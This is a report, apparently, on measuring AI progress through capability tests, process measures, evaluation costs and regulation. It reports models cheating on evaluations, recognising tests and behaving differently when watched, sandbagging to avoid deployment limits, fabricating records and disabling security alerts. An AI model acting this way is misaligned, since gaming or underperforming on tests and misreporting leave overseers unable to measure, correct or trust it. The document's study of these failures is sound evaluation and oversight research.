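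OpenAI also found that models had seen test material during training, a problem known as contamination. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These were worth about six points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Contamination can affect any public test, whether or not anyone is aiming for a high score, so this is only partly a case of Goodhart's law.

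OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set on which the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests reject correct work, which lowers scores, while others pass incomplete fixes, which raises them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

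A company that used the 57-point rise as a sign of faster progress would not have known how much of it came from better programming. Outsiders could investigate because the tasks were public. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI now wants more privately written tests, which are harder to contaminate but also harder for outsiders to check.

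### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow as cheating. In some cases the model obtained hidden information about the answers. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

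| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate of the model's ability is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR normally counts cheating as failure, since the model has not done the task. This can understate its ability, because it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits the model with long projects it never carried out. Excluding the attempts where it cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the resulting estimate has a wide interval.

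METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. With a tripwire at 16 hours, only the second and third would have triggered a response. A company therefore has to fix the scoring rule when it sets the tripwire. Otherwise, it can choose the rule after seeing the result.

METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Because the outside test had failed, METR had to base this on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's own figures from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

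The testing company Gray Swan found cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. A low rate is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark lowered the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one task.

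### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. Researchers often look for it in a model's written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published research with Apollo on a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

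Explicit mentions of an alignment test stayed at zero on capability tests, which is some reassurance for anyone tracking ability. But a broader kind of reasoning, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", increased on both capability and alignment tests. Metagaming is any reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario, such as whether hidden tests would catch a shortcut.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes evidence that models' awareness of being tested affects their behavior. A model behaved covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks. A model that seems honest in a test may therefore be less honest in ordinary use.

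Models can also do worse when they suspect a test. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. All six did worse on the test than in the real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the real cases only approximately matched the test. Some had misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

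Other studies from 2026 measured different things, so their results do not form a single trend. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are closer to an upper limit than to the rate at which models normally recognize tests, because the researchers asked the models directly.

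Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internals for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, and found them in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

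Frequent testing is also vulnerable, because a model's awareness of being tested can change between snapshots. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) compared two versions of an open model that differed only by about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned being in a test roughly twice as often. A developer comparing weekly scores might mistake such a shift for a change in ability or conduct.

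A model's awareness of being tested may also become harder to see. In one OpenAI test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the capabilities stage and o3's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. METR similarly said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, since they might have learned to evade detection.

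### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, is the most direct threat to a capability test. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 learned that scoring above a certain level would stop its deployment. It deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of cases at the end of the capabilities stage and in 10.8% in the released version. Capability thresholds create a similar incentive, because a high score can delay or restrict a model's real deployment. But the scenario stated that consequence explicitly, which an ordinary test might not do.

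*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect hidden ability. One team trained five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless given a password. A second team investigated for up to 160 person-hours without training the models and classified only one correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three normal models as underperforming. After up to 80 more hours in which it could train the models, it classified two correctly.

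Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model. Some honest models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything, but testers can still use this method to measure what a model can do.

The method is limited because the example had to come from the same kind of task as the test, and testers may not have a correct answer for a dangerous task that nobody has done before. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to correct than models that decide for themselves to underperform. The experiment is perhaps more informative about dishonest developers, because the first team trained its models specifically to fool evaluators. Outside testers who can only prompt a model would have difficulty catching such a developer, so they also need permission to train the model.

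### Checking one signal against another

The table gives the main ways to distort each signal, with a second signal that could help to expose the problem.

| Signal | Who can distort it | What an outsider might notice | Useful second signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capability test | The company, through weak elicitation or choice of snapshot; the model, by underperforming | The score jumps after outsiders add tools or a little training | The work staff trust the model to do |
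| Weekly short test | The company, by training on the questions; the model, by recognising them | The model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty | A full test with fresh tasks |
| Time horizon | The tester, through the scoring rule; the model, by cheating | The estimate changes greatly under another reasonable rule | Results on long real projects |
| AI's share of commits | The company, by relabelling authorship; staff, by committing AI's code as their own | The share jumps when the counting rule changes | Compute used by coding agents |
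| Share of work that AI leads | The company, by changing definitions; the model, when it rates the work, as Claude does | People rate a sample differently | Records of researchers' time |
| Staff surveys | The company, through wording; staff who know which answer is welcome | Answers change when an outsider runs the survey | Compute efficiency |
| Distribution of compute | The company, by moving jobs between categories | The categories change but the jobs do not | Logs of what AI agents did |
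| Perplexity | The company, by training on similar text or moving effort to post-training | The result is much worse on new text | Capability tests after post-training |

A second signal helps only if the same fault doesn't affect both. If a model wrote the agent logs and also rated how much of the work AI had led, its mistakes could make the logs and ratings agree. A company that wanted to hide automation could also relabel both commits and compute, although it would need more people to cooperate than if it relabeled only one.

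### Are routine records harder to fake than a test?

One argument for process measures is that routine records are harder to fake than the results of a scheduled test. A company can prepare for a test, and a model can detect one, as some cars' software detected emissions tests. Companies keep daily payroll and compute records for reasons unrelated to safety. Chan and colleagues point out that companies already track research spending for budgeting and tax, and probably track compute closely to control costs. A company that falsified these records could mislead its own managers and tax authorities as well as its evaluators.

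This argument is strongest for totals, because the company still decides which category each item belongs to. Suppose it uses $8 billion of compute, including $3 billion to run its own AI agents. If it relabels $1 billion of the agents' work as experiments, internal inference falls from 37.5% to 25% of compute, but the total still matches the bills. To find the change, an evaluator would need the log of individual jobs and enough expertise to understand what each job did.

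Written rules can also differ from practice. Chan and colleagues note that a list of what AI may do without approval is not very informative if managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them. Outside evaluators often need the company's help to find such differences, as METR did at Anthropic.

AI systems now produce some of the records. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In another case, an OpenAI agent turned off security alerts because it treated them as covered by a user's instruction not to send Slack messages. An automatic log can therefore be wrong even if no one at the company has tried to change it.

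Outside evaluators can make relabelling riskier by choosing for themselves which records to inspect. If one job in ten had the wrong label, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such job 99.5% of the time. The evaluators would still have to recognise that the label was wrong, and the company could leave jobs out of the log before the sample was drawn. Comparing the total compute used by the logged jobs with the compute bills would help reveal large omissions.

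## What each approach costs

Checking capability tests against process measures has the drawbacks of both. Capability tests use computation, staff time and sometimes outside experts, and they can delay a release. Most process measures need little computation, but they expose information that companies want to keep secret or that employees consider private.

### The price of a test run

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time, so testing one model costs at most $20,400 (68 × $300). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

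Most of the money goes to failed attempts. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247, but its other 66 attempts all ran out of budget. On a test this hard, a weak model can cost as much to assess as a strong one.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost rose to more than $220,000. Every solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384, above the original $300 limit. A spending limit therefore also limits elicitation, and in a test of a dangerous ability, the cheaper run would have missed things the model could do for someone willing to spend a little more.

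Repeated runs also raise the cost. Astra solved one problem in all six runs, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when testers move from a single model to a system of several agents (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). If the variation is random, halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, which would raise the cost of a $20,400 test to $81,600.

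Scoring is cheap only when a computer can do it. Epoch AI requires proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step, because checking ordinary proofs takes experts a lot of time. The requirement makes the task harder for the model. People needed 1.2 million lines of code to convert an AI's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem into Lean. No similar program can check a plan for a biology experiment, so a developer still has to pay experts to grade it.

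Tests also become less useful as their problems are solved, because future models may see the solutions in training. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Epoch AI plans to exclude solved problems when it compares future models.

Replacing worn-out tests can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his company would have to buy information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted the test.

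In separate work, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year. Even at the lower rate, a $20,400 budget that covers 68 tasks this year would cover only 22 next year.

### Experts and comparison groups

Human trials can cost more than the computation. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its first productivity trial. At that rate, paying 20 experts to use a model for 16 hours each would cost $48,000.

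A comparison group working without the model could cost far more. In the trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. Paying 20 people for 15 eight-hour days would cost $360,000, almost nine tenths of the trial's total of $408,000. This cost grows as models improve, because testers need tasks that take people longer to challenge the models. Asking graders to estimate the time, as Anthropic did, is much cheaper but makes the result less certain.

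A developer can save money by reusing a comparison group's results. Chan and colleagues note that when a human baseline already exists, comparing it with AI working alone costs very little extra. But they warn that human performance is harder to reproduce than AI performance, so comparisons between trials held at different times may be unreliable.

### Which process measures are cheap

Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each of their 14 metrics is to collect and how sensitive the information is. The table lists nine of the metrics.

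| Metric | Feasibility | What takes the effort | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of spending | High | Separating compute from other research costs | Moderate |
| Staff surveys | High | Keeping staff willing to answer | Low |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Measuring performance consistently | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | Sorting jobs into categories | High |
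| Researchers' time | Moderate | Writing the software and protecting privacy | Low to moderate |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Moderate | Recruiting experts and matching tasks | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Choosing which decisions to track | High |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Low to moderate | Defining defects and tracing who wrote what | Moderate to high |
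| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Building systems to detect them | Moderate to high |

Capital share and headcount are nearly free to track because companies already keep accounts and personnel records. Randomised comparisons are expensive because someone has to pay the participants. Defect records need less outside labour but more organisation. For each piece of AI-produced work in the sample, the company would have to record who reviewed it, which defects they found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. An error in a scientific analysis may not come to light until long after publication.

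Some figures are fairly easy to collect but risky to share. The distribution of compute, which helps explain changes in capital share, is among the most sensitive on the list.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could also hide a sharp acceleration at one company behind slower growth at the others. Someone would still need to see each company's figures to detect it.

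Employees also lose privacy if the company tracks their time. Outside organisations could write the tracking software so that each company doesn't have to build its own.

Sharing records with outsiders also gives attackers another place to look for them. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026, attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case. An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets needs security closer to the developer's own, which is a considerable expense for a small nonprofit.

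### An illustrative budget

Suppose a company's full battery consists of ten automated test sets, each costing as much as one Erdős run, and the $408,000 expert trial described above, and that the battery takes ten staff four weeks. A METR job advertisement for researchers offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with a midpoint of about $6,700 a week. At that rate, one battery would cost $880,000.

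The company could run this battery twice a year, or it could use the two-stage design, running a tenth of the automated tasks every week and the full battery only after an alarm. The table assumes that two staff work on the weekly tests all year and that one alarm occurs.

| Yearly cost | Two full batteries | Weekly tests and one full battery |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | $408,000 | $1,265,000 |
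| Experts and comparison group | $816,000 | $408,000 |
| Staff | $536,000 | $965,000 |
| Total | $1.76 million | $2.64 million |

On these assumptions, the weekly plan costs 50% more. It replaces one expert trial with a lot of computation and staff time, because someone has to repair the tests and check the results every week.

The total cost depends heavily on the number of alarms. One false alarm a year corresponds to an error rate of about 2% a week. At the 5% rate used earlier, the company would run an average of 2.6 unnecessary full batteries a year, and the total would rise to about $4 million. It could avoid some of these batteries by spending another $20,400 on fresh tasks before starting an $880,000 battery.

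Cutting the weekly spending limit from $300 to $60 a task would reduce the total to $1.79 million, close to the cost of two full batteries. But a $60 limit would have stopped both of Astra's successful attempts in the official Erdős run, so the cheaper test would also be less sensitive.

If computation became three times as expensive, two batteries would cost about $2.6 million and the weekly plan about $5.2 million. Even the weekly plan would be a small expense for a leading developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts top AI companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, and the weekly plan would cost less than 0.03% of the lower figure.

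### The cost of waiting

Delaying a release can easily cost more than running the tests. If a company expected a new model to bring in an extra $50 million a week, waiting four weeks for a full set of tests would put off $200 million of sales. Much of that money would arrive later, but some customers might go to a competitor that released first. The company would therefore have a much stronger reason to shorten a test than to make it cheaper.

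Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They also often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so a larger budget would not necessarily let them test more thoroughly.

Rolling evaluation could reduce the delay, because its short tests run during training and can show early which abilities need a closer look. The company can then recruit experts and prepare safeguards before the model is finished. After an alarm, limiting access to the model would cost far less than halting training, which leaves expensive chips idle, though staff would lose some of the model's help.

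### Who pays the evaluators, and how many there are

Funding for outside evaluation has grown quickly. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The figures are not directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. Under an earlier grant, METR received about $17 million of the $38 million it shared with RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

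Other evaluators have grown too. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 and $600,000 for computation in July. The computation grant would pay for 29 Erdős runs at the fixed budget, but fewer than three efforts as extensive as the one with Astra.

Hiring more people is harder than raising more money. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Paying 50 people the middle salary in its job advertisement would cost $17.5 million a year, so $71 million would cover about four years of salaries if METR spent it on nothing else. But if METR placed a team of six at each of five companies, as it has at Anthropic, it would need 30 people, well over half its staff. Some of METR's staff work in operations and policy and could not do this job.

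A permanent team of six would cost between $1.5 million and $2.7 million a year in base salaries. On the same basis, METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, with four researchers, would have cost roughly $210,000 to $380,000. That is less than the cost of the illustrative full battery, but the estimate excludes the time of the Anthropic staff who gathered and analysed much of the data.

METR relies on donations, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers to run their models.

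At the prices above, a year of weekly tests would use about $1 million of computation, so free access is valuable. METR could probably afford to pay for some of that computation now. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer didn't want to share, so companies have influence over an evaluator even if they pay it nothing. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. He thinks this is much of the reason testing periods are short and access is limited.

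Anthropic has chosen to pay some evaluators directly. According to CNBC, it will fund Faculty's work because the work is urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Faculty is a specialist AI business owned by Accenture. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, warns that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue may start approving whatever those developers do.

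Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, to choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The smallest contribution would pay for the weekly plan in the table almost four times over. Assessors working with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

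Such a fund would stop a company from punishing an unfavourable report by hiring a different assessor next time. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors would also need enough access, a protected way to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate. Without those rules, a company could pay its full share and still give the assessor only three days with the model.

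## What authorities can see and do between tests

Only a law can require a company to give its assessors enough time and access, or to act on what they find. Most rules so far concern releases and accidents. A government that wanted to respond to a continuous signal, such as a rise in the share of research that AI does, would need six things.

To act on a figure that a company reports between tests, an authority would need a defined measure, so that two companies reporting the same figure mean the same thing. It would also need lawful access to the underlying records and some way to verify them, because the company may have reasons to distort them. It would need a threshold at which action is required, and the legal power to enforce that action. Finally, it would need enough time and skilled staff to do all this before the figure goes out of date.

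Without a threshold for action, an office that receives worrying figures every month has no particular reason to act this month if it didn't act last month. If it has a threshold but can't check the figures, it depends on the company to report having crossed it.

A common measure may be the hardest of the six to get. Sarma and colleagues want developers to start tracking AI's role in their research now, in standard formats they could later share. They doubt companies will do this alone, so they suggest industry commitments or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange.

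### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code.

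The Code combines full assessments with something close to rolling evaluation. A company that signs it must choose "trigger points" along a model's life and run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at each point. The company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who gets access to the model, among other things. The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but depending on the results, the company may have to look more closely or run the full process.

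The company must carry out the full process at least before it puts a model on the market. It must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, which a schedule based only on new training runs could miss. The company must finish the reassessment before it puts a deliberate change of this kind on the market.

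The company does this testing itself, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, mostly learns the results from reports. The office receives a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it believes the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report. For a company's most capable models on the market, an updated report is normally due at least every six months.

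The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop other models and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. But it doesn't define a way to measure any of this, so the AI Office might be unable to compare two companies.

Companies also set their own risk thresholds, so each one decides how much risk it will accept. CSET points out that they have to define the thresholds in advance, which stops them from relaxing a standard just before a release.

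The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can first request documents and other information, and can fine a company that doesn't respond or gives a misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets it request access to the model through an API or other technical means, and to the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists model recalls among the possible enforcement actions.

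The Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can formally prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission can also investigate without an alert.

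A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than its legal powers do. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that the office had exceptional people but too few, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also said that urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for watching the frontier of AI development, and proposed a foresight unit to do it. Without such a unit, the office could have all the powers it needed and still learn about an acceleration only from press reports.

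### The American states

California passed SB 53, its frontier AI transparency law, in 2025. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

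This is unusual because it covers models the public has never seen. But the office gets only a summary of the company's own assessment, without the underlying records, and the word "any" suggests that a company that has made no new assessment may have little to send. The summaries are also confidential. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but the California Legislature's analysis of the bill describes it as covering safety incidents in anonymised and combined form, so it would not show that one company's research had sped up.

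The law also holds developers to their own published commitments, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains. A company's own threshold for the pace of research could therefore become legally binding, even though the state never chose one. If a company promised stronger safeguards once its pace doubled and then didn't apply them, it could be breaking California law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still considers transparency insufficient by itself. A leading developer could easily afford the maximum civil penalty of $1 million. Legislators cut it from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

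Two other California measures are SB 813, which concerns independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which concerns a register of AI auditors. A register of auditors does not give the state any measurements it could act on.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, in 2026. The bill provides for annual audits from 2028. These would add the outside check that California's summaries lack, but they could miss an acceleration for almost a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

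### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reports. This is the closest the US government has come to endorsing continuous monitoring. But nobody can enforce the accord, and NPR found that no law yet required developers to submit to outside evaluation.

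The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go much further. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive summaries of risk from internal use every three months. A company could ask for a different schedule, as in California, but the Under Secretary would have to approve it.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor for what the bill calls "ongoing assessment". This would apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The assessor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the company at the same time. If new information convinced it that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send an extra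 report. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The order could be narrow, for example by letting staff keep using a model for ordinary coding but not for running training experiments until security improved. Breaking the order could cost a company up to $10 million a day.

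The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. As training methods improved, developers could therefore build equally capable models with less computation, and those models could fall outside the bill's definition. This matters less for the largest companies, which would probably also have a model above the threshold.

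Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Even if it became law on 1 January 2027, the first assessment report could easily take until the end of 2028. The government would have until the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. Companies would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, and the first report could take another six months. The bill sets no similar delay for emergency orders.

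Industry critics of an earlier draft also complained about aggressive audits and data sharing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In June, OpenAI proposed putting requirements from the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law, stopping states from adding their own, and strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, so a state could lose the chance to set a stricter reporting schedule.

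### What the government testing institutes can do

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have technical skill that many regulators lack. The drafters of the EU Code cited the UK institute as a model because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and recruiting quickly. They also noted that it had no regulation to enforce. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill that would change this.

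The institutes can therefore test a model when a developer cooperates, as the UK institute did with Mythos 5.2, but they can't order the developer to respond to the results. The June draft of the US legislation would have written CAISI into law and had it certify the outside auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill would instead have the new Under Secretary license the auditors.

The table sets out what each authority gets and what it could do next.

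| Authority | What it receives | How often | Who verifies it | What it may then order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Companies' risk frameworks and Model Reports | Before a model goes on the market; usually every six months for the most capable | Outside evaluators in some cases; the Commission or its experts, if it opens an evaluation | Information, access to the model, a recall; it can also impose fines |
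| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | No outside check required | No pause; the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million |
| Illinois, under SB 315 | Results of outside audits | Yearly from 2028 | The auditor | Nothing based on an audit before 2028 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Developers' registrations at first | Main duties begin in January 2027 | The company supplies the information | Nothing under the main duties before 2027 |
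| White House, under the accord | Whatever companies choose to share | No binding schedule | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with | Nothing enforceable |
| US Commerce Department, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Internal risk summaries; outside assessments; incident reports | Every three months; at least every six months; within 72 hours | A licensed assessor | An extra assessment; an emergency restriction or suspension |
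| UK and US testing institutes | Access to models, by agreement | When developers cooperate | The institutes' own staff | Nothing |

### A doubled pace with no new release

Suppose an outside evaluator reports on 1 December 2026 that AI has doubled the pace at which a company improves its models, slightly more than METR found at Anthropic. The company has signed the EU Code. It has released nothing new, but its staff are using a much stronger model than its customers have.

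The EU duty to update the Model Report every six months probably doesn't apply, because a company can skip the update if the model on the market has not changed since the last one. The duty to update early also fits poorly, because it depends on the risks of the model that the report covers, and faster research at the company doesn't make that model more dangerous.

The rules on the company's risk framework fit better. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and it must keep that estimate up to date. If it had estimated 12 months, a doubled pace would suggest about six. The company must also reassess the whole framework if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is becoming inadequate. One of the Code's examples is a material change in how the company develops models, if the company can foresee that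 the change will make the risks unacceptable.

The report probably triggers a duty, but the company decides whether the condition is met. The Code sets no deadline for the reassessment, except that one must take place at least every 12 months. Once the company approves an updated framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

The Commission could act sooner by sending a request for information, perhaps within days of the report, asking for the efficiency records and the unreleased model's test results. The company might answer that the Act covers only models on the EU market. The Code also covers models that signatories are developing or using, but it is voluntary. A dispute over coverage could take longer than the request itself. A recall would be the wrong measure, because customers would lose the older model while staff still had the stronger one.

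In California, the report is not a safety incident, so the ordinary schedule applies. If the company had sent its last summary on 1 November, the next would be due around 1 February. At the doubled pace, the two months until then would bring as much progress as four used to. The summary might mention the acceleration if the company had assessed its effect on risk. The state could act earlier only if it had evidence that the company was breaking a published commitment. New York's law would take effect a month after the report, and the Illinois audits more than a year after it.

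If the FRONTIER Act had already been in force for several years, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment on the day of the report. If the assessor needed two weeks to conclude that its last favourable finding no longer held, its own report would have to reach the government by day 21. The company would have a week to describe its response, and the assessor another week to judge it. The Under Secretary would have both documents by day 42. That is far quicker than anything in the current rules, but those six weeks would still bring as much progress as 12 weeks at the old pace.

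### Would an order survive in court?

An emergency order under the bill would be hard to justify with a report about the pace of research. The Secretary would have to find that a specific model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A report that research is going twice as fast doesn't identify a model or how it could contribute to such an incident.

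The company would also dispute the figure. It could point to a wide margin of error, to another benchmark that showed a smaller acceleration, or to a change in its own record-keeping. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it.

The timetable would also be tight. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. If the company applied for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain to issue a final order. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on the latest facts.

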